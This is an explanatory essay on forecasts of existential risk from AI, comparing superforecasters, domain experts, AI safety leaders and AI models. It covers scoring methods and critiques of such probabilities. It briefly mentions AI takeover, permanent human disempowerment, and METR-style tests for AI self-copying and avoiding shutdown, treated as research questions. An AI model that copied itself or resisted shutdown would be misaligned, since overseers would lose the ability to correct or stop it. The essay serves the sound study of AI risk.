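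FRI gave XPT participants earlier estimates of AI risk, including Carlsmith's. Four of the seven figures on its list were exactly 5%, and one commenter suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number. A participant who put AI extinction at 22% thought the list had instead discouraged high estimates by making anything above 10% look extreme. Since the superforecasters saw the same list, it can't explain the gap unless the experts were more easily influenced by it.

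In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody will soon find out whether they were right. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The pattern in the forecasts fits their explanation, but it would also appear if AI were harmless for years and then became very dangerous.

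### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI tested whether more time and closer attention would help. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them.

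Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These small changes did not all come from the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

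The result makes it unlikely that superforecasters gave low numbers in the XPT simply because they hadn't spent enough time on the question. But FRI chose participants for their strong disagreement, so these participants may have been harder to persuade than a typical superforecaster or expert.

The two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with the sceptics giving it a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. The project defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The groups disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

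The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that long chains of theoretical reasoning helped much in predicting the future. The concerned group saw a closer parallel in what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. One reader of the study pointed out that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, since the historical record supports the other side. The concerned group may therefore have favoured theory because of the position it was defending, not out of a general habit of mind.

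Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would come soon and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of their best cruxes to close only 1.2 points of a typical pair's 22.7-point gap by 2030.

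The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left several million people alive in a booming economy would not count. FRI also asked about the chance that more than 60% of people would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The groups were closer in relative terms on this broader outcome, but still far apart.

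The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing. This comparison changes both the deadline and the outcome, so it can't show how much each one matters, but it does show that many of the sceptics expected serious harm from AI eventually.

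### The estimates in 2026, and who counts as an expert

By spring 2026 superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of LEAP, its regular panel on AI, whether most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It defined AGI as affordable AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Both groups gave an 80% chance of such agreement. If it happened, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

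The superforecasters gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (half of 80%), compared with 13% by 2070 in the earlier survey. Part of the increase comes from the new definition, which leaves out physical work, but opinions also changed. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have affected society by 2040, superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average by 0.39 points, about twice as much as experts did.

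LEAP asked its experts about AI catastrophe again in May and June 2026. Their median forecast was 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives expert medians for 2100 of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

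FRI's post on these results gives only the experts' medians for AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have changed their 2022 estimate of 2.13%. They do expect smaller disasters. Their median estimate was a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts.

Leaders in AI safety gave much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not just AI. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they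 did not think was necessarily bad.

| Experts | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI extinction | 3% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe | 5% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse from AI | 20% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 25% |

The 2022 experts gave more than twice the risk of AI catastrophe that the 2026 experts did, for nearly the same outcome. FRI drew the two groups differently, so the gap doesn't mean that experts became less worried. LEAP includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, while the XPT's experts came heavily from effective altruism.

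The selection effect was even stronger at the summit, because few people who think the danger is small would build a career on preventing it. One critic added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and had given them essays promoting those ideas. The organisers replied that many attendees had thought about the questions long before the summit and had probably answered before reading the essays.

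Samotsvety's 25% for takeover looks typical of the AI safety leaders' answers but very high compared with those of LEAP's experts. The XPT's experts gave an estimate for AI catastrophe nearly six times that of the 2022 superforecasters, while the estimate from LEAP's experts was little more than twice the superforecasters'.

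## Who has been more accurate about AI, and does that show whose estimate for 2100 to trust?

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the first 38 XPT questions to resolve, which covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

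Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
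| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' shows how strongly that result favours the experts. The four factors range from 2.2 to 3.7. If the results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65. But all four resulted from the rapid improvement of large language models, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

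The experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists in both fields expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less so. The AI experts' greater accuracy may therefore come partly from a general expectation of rapid progress in their own field, as well as from knowledge of it.

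Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

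### Other forecasts of AI progress

Skilled forecasters had already made the same mistake in a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but Hypermind's forecasts were still too low. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Anyone can join Metaculus, so forecasting well evidently did not require a research career.

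Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and belongs to the LEAP panel, reviewed more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that over 18 months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took "six months" in their predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

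Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Experts also made large errors. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by December 2027. He also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

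Todd's comparison is less rigorous than the XPT scoring. He chose the questions, and company leaders rarely state probabilities that anyone can score. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so fast progress supports his case. But the errors he lists in his own forecasts were in the same direction as everyone else's.

Scott Alexander thinks that forecasting usually works but that AI is an exception. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. He notes that in summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. He adds that some experts don't agree that anything is wrong with the methods. Their view is reasonable because one trend that moves faster than expected will make dozens of related forecasts miss in the same direction, even if the forecasters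 reasoned well.

### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating danger?

A forecaster can underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will improve and still be right about its effects. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. The record on benchmarks is a reason to trust experts more about when AGI will arrive. But most of the gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters came from their views of what AGI would do, which benchmarks don't test.

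The Forecasting Research Institute sorted XPT participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. More and less accurate forecasters gave similar estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This test had little chance of finding a link specific to AI, because the accuracy score combined all the subjects. Someone who was right about language models and wrong about hydrogen would get an average score. People who were worried about AI and people who weren't had also given similar answers to many of the near-term questions, so no outcome to those questions could have favoured either side.

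Groups with strong records also disagree with each other. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results listed forecasters whom Alexander had singled out for repeated success, including Samotsvety and Metaculus. These forecasters gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter warned that the sample was tiny and that its members move in the same social circles.

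More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91). Either way, the question concerns timelines more than danger.

### Reciprocal scoring

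FRI needed a way to reward good forecasts about 2050 and 2100 without waiting for them to resolve. It used a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), developed for questions with no checkable answer. In its basic form, the organisers recruit people with strong records and split them into two separate groups. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

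The obvious danger is that everyone settles on a lazy answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work, and they win only if all three give the same number, whichever it is. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always does the serious work, and everyone believes that such work leads to the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

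A short model shows why honesty should pay. A forecaster's satisfaction is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where f is the forecast, θ the true answer, f̄ the average forecast and C(e) the cost of effort. The weights α and π measure how much the forecaster cares about the truth and about the prize. The best forecast is then a weighted average of two guesses:

f = (α × best guess of θ + π × best guess of f̄) / (α + π).

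The model assumes that each person's evidence is unbiased. A person's best guess of the truth is therefore also their best guess of what others will say on average, and they gain nothing by reporting anything else.

But if everyone's evidence is off by the same amount b, the average is θ + b. The people who report θ + b win the prizes, and the scores are the same as they would be if b were zero. The method therefore can't detect an error that everyone shares, though it can reward effort and agreement.

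Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They said they would score some participants against the outcomes and others against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, which is reciprocal scoring. The two groups' median errors were almost identical, at −0.53 and −0.52 on a scale where lower is better. The median for people with no reward for accuracy was −0.34. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring. A panel of superforecasters is a good stand-in for the truth on questions like these, which closed within four weeks, but nobody knows whether it is for questions about 2100.

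In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The people who predicted these answers best were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, gave a median estimate of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

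Hadshar points to some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions. If the same holds over long periods, superforecasters' low estimates deserve more weight. But she adds that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may already know what their colleagues think.

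The 2025 results weaken the argument further. If low risk estimates reflected generally better judgement, the people who did best on the 38 resolved questions should have tended to give low estimates too, and they didn't. Skill at predicting other people's forecasts might still reflect a kind of long-range judgement that near-term questions don't test, but the XPT has produced no evidence of this.

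### What could the outcome in 2100 prove?

The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 97%. If 2100 arrives without such an extinction, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. An observer who had thought each group equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters a 50.7% chance of being right. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in their favour, the observer would need to see about 112 independent risks with the same pair of forecasts pass without disaster.

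If AI does cause extinction, the evidence favours the experts by 3/0.38, or about 8, and nobody is left to keep score.

An AI catastrophe is easier to learn from than extinction, because most people could survive it. The experts gave it a 12% chance by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 2.13%. If it happens, that will be evidence for the experts' estimate over the superforecasters' by a factor of 5.6. Reaching 2100 without one would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.11, so whose estimate to trust would still be an open question after more than 70 years.

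### Are such probabilities any use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on estimates of AI existential risk at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can work out how often a large asteroid should hit because they have seen thousands of small impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster can support only with a track record.

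Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record helps. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because the two subjects have so little in common. Mistakes about very rare events also barely affect ordinary scores. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second.

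The trillion figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, as XPT participants largely did, a rough calculation lowers the number to about 80,000. Only about 800 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%. A large research programme could conceivably collect that many, but applying the results to AI would still require assuming that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over.

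Narayanan and Kapoor also reject reciprocal scoring as a solution. It works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and they think there is little evidence about AI extinction to find. In any future tournament, participants could win by repeating the published XPT medians. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates are generally too high, partly because worry about AI draws people into forecasting. That explanation fits the XPT's superforecasters poorly, since few of them had ties to effective altruism and their estimates were low.

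They object to basing public policy on forecasts of AI risk, but not to making such forecasts for research or private decisions. They think a government that imposes burdens on people owes them a justification, and that a guess doesn't provide one.

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, defended the numbers in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that politicians who debate AI risk already assume it is large enough to matter but rarely state how large. Published forecasts give them a starting point for explaining why they are more or less worried. He said the experts and superforecasters "might both be wrong", but readers can at least see where they disagree. He compared this to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s.

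The comparison with inflation is only partly apt, because economists find out every year how wrong the surveys were. But Karger's case for publishing the numbers depends on their being clear enough to argue about, not on their accuracy. He also conceded that policymakers find it hard to act on a "black box number" without an explanation of the mechanisms behind it, a complaint similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

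He also acknowledged that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the public to estimate extinction risk as odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, the estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An FRI staff member, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, most of whom had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. Even a small fraction of the effect seen in the public would exceed the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

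### Whom Lifland and Yagudin would listen to

Without scores to settle the matter, people have to decide whom to trust on other grounds. In September 2022 Lifland ranked the sources he would defer to on AI risk. He put individuals with good judgement who had spent a lot of time on the question first, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI timelines. Samotsvety's aggregates came second, and an aggregate of superforecasters came third. Individual AI experts with good judgement who had thought less about the risk came fourth, although he was unsure of their place and thought they might rank as high as second. He gave little weight to anything else. He set Metaculus aside because he guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report.

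Lifland ranks people partly by how long they have spent on the question, which is reasonable when outcomes can't settle it. But people who spend years on AI risk were often worried about it to begin with, and his other criterion, good judgement, is one he assesses himself.

A reader asked whether any consensus among AI experts could move Samotsvety's forecasts by ten percentage points. Lifland, who put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%, said he would drop to 70% if a survey of machine learning researchers gave an average of about 25% and their answers were fairly coherent. If the answers were as inconsistent as in past surveys, the average would have to be about 10% for him to make the same change.

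Yagudin replied that AI researchers' views do or can inform his own. Language researchers had surprised him with their scepticism about scaling. In the same survey, 57% of them agreed that recent work was a significant step towards AGI, and he said a much higher or lower figure would probably have changed his views. But he found it "puzzling and hard to interpret" that 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. His openness to researchers' views fits the review he wrote with Leech, which tentatively favoured machine learning practitioners who also forecast.

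### Forecasts by AI

Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also published risk estimates made by AI models, on a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading systems. At launch, the median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last figure is more than twice the 5% that LEAP's experts gave for a similar question, and almost the same as the 12% from the XPT's experts. The agreement with the XPT may not be independent support, since the models probably had access to the published estimates.

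FRI takes the models seriously because in July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on FRI's benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander points out that researchers still need to learn how far this skill declines on less ordinary questions, and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress just as people have. Models can answer thousands of questions, which may help with questions about rare events that do resolve, but this won't settle the forecasts for 2100 any sooner. If no AI catastrophe has happened by then, that outcome will have been 1.08 times as likely under the LEAP experts' estimate of 5% as under the models' 12.3%.
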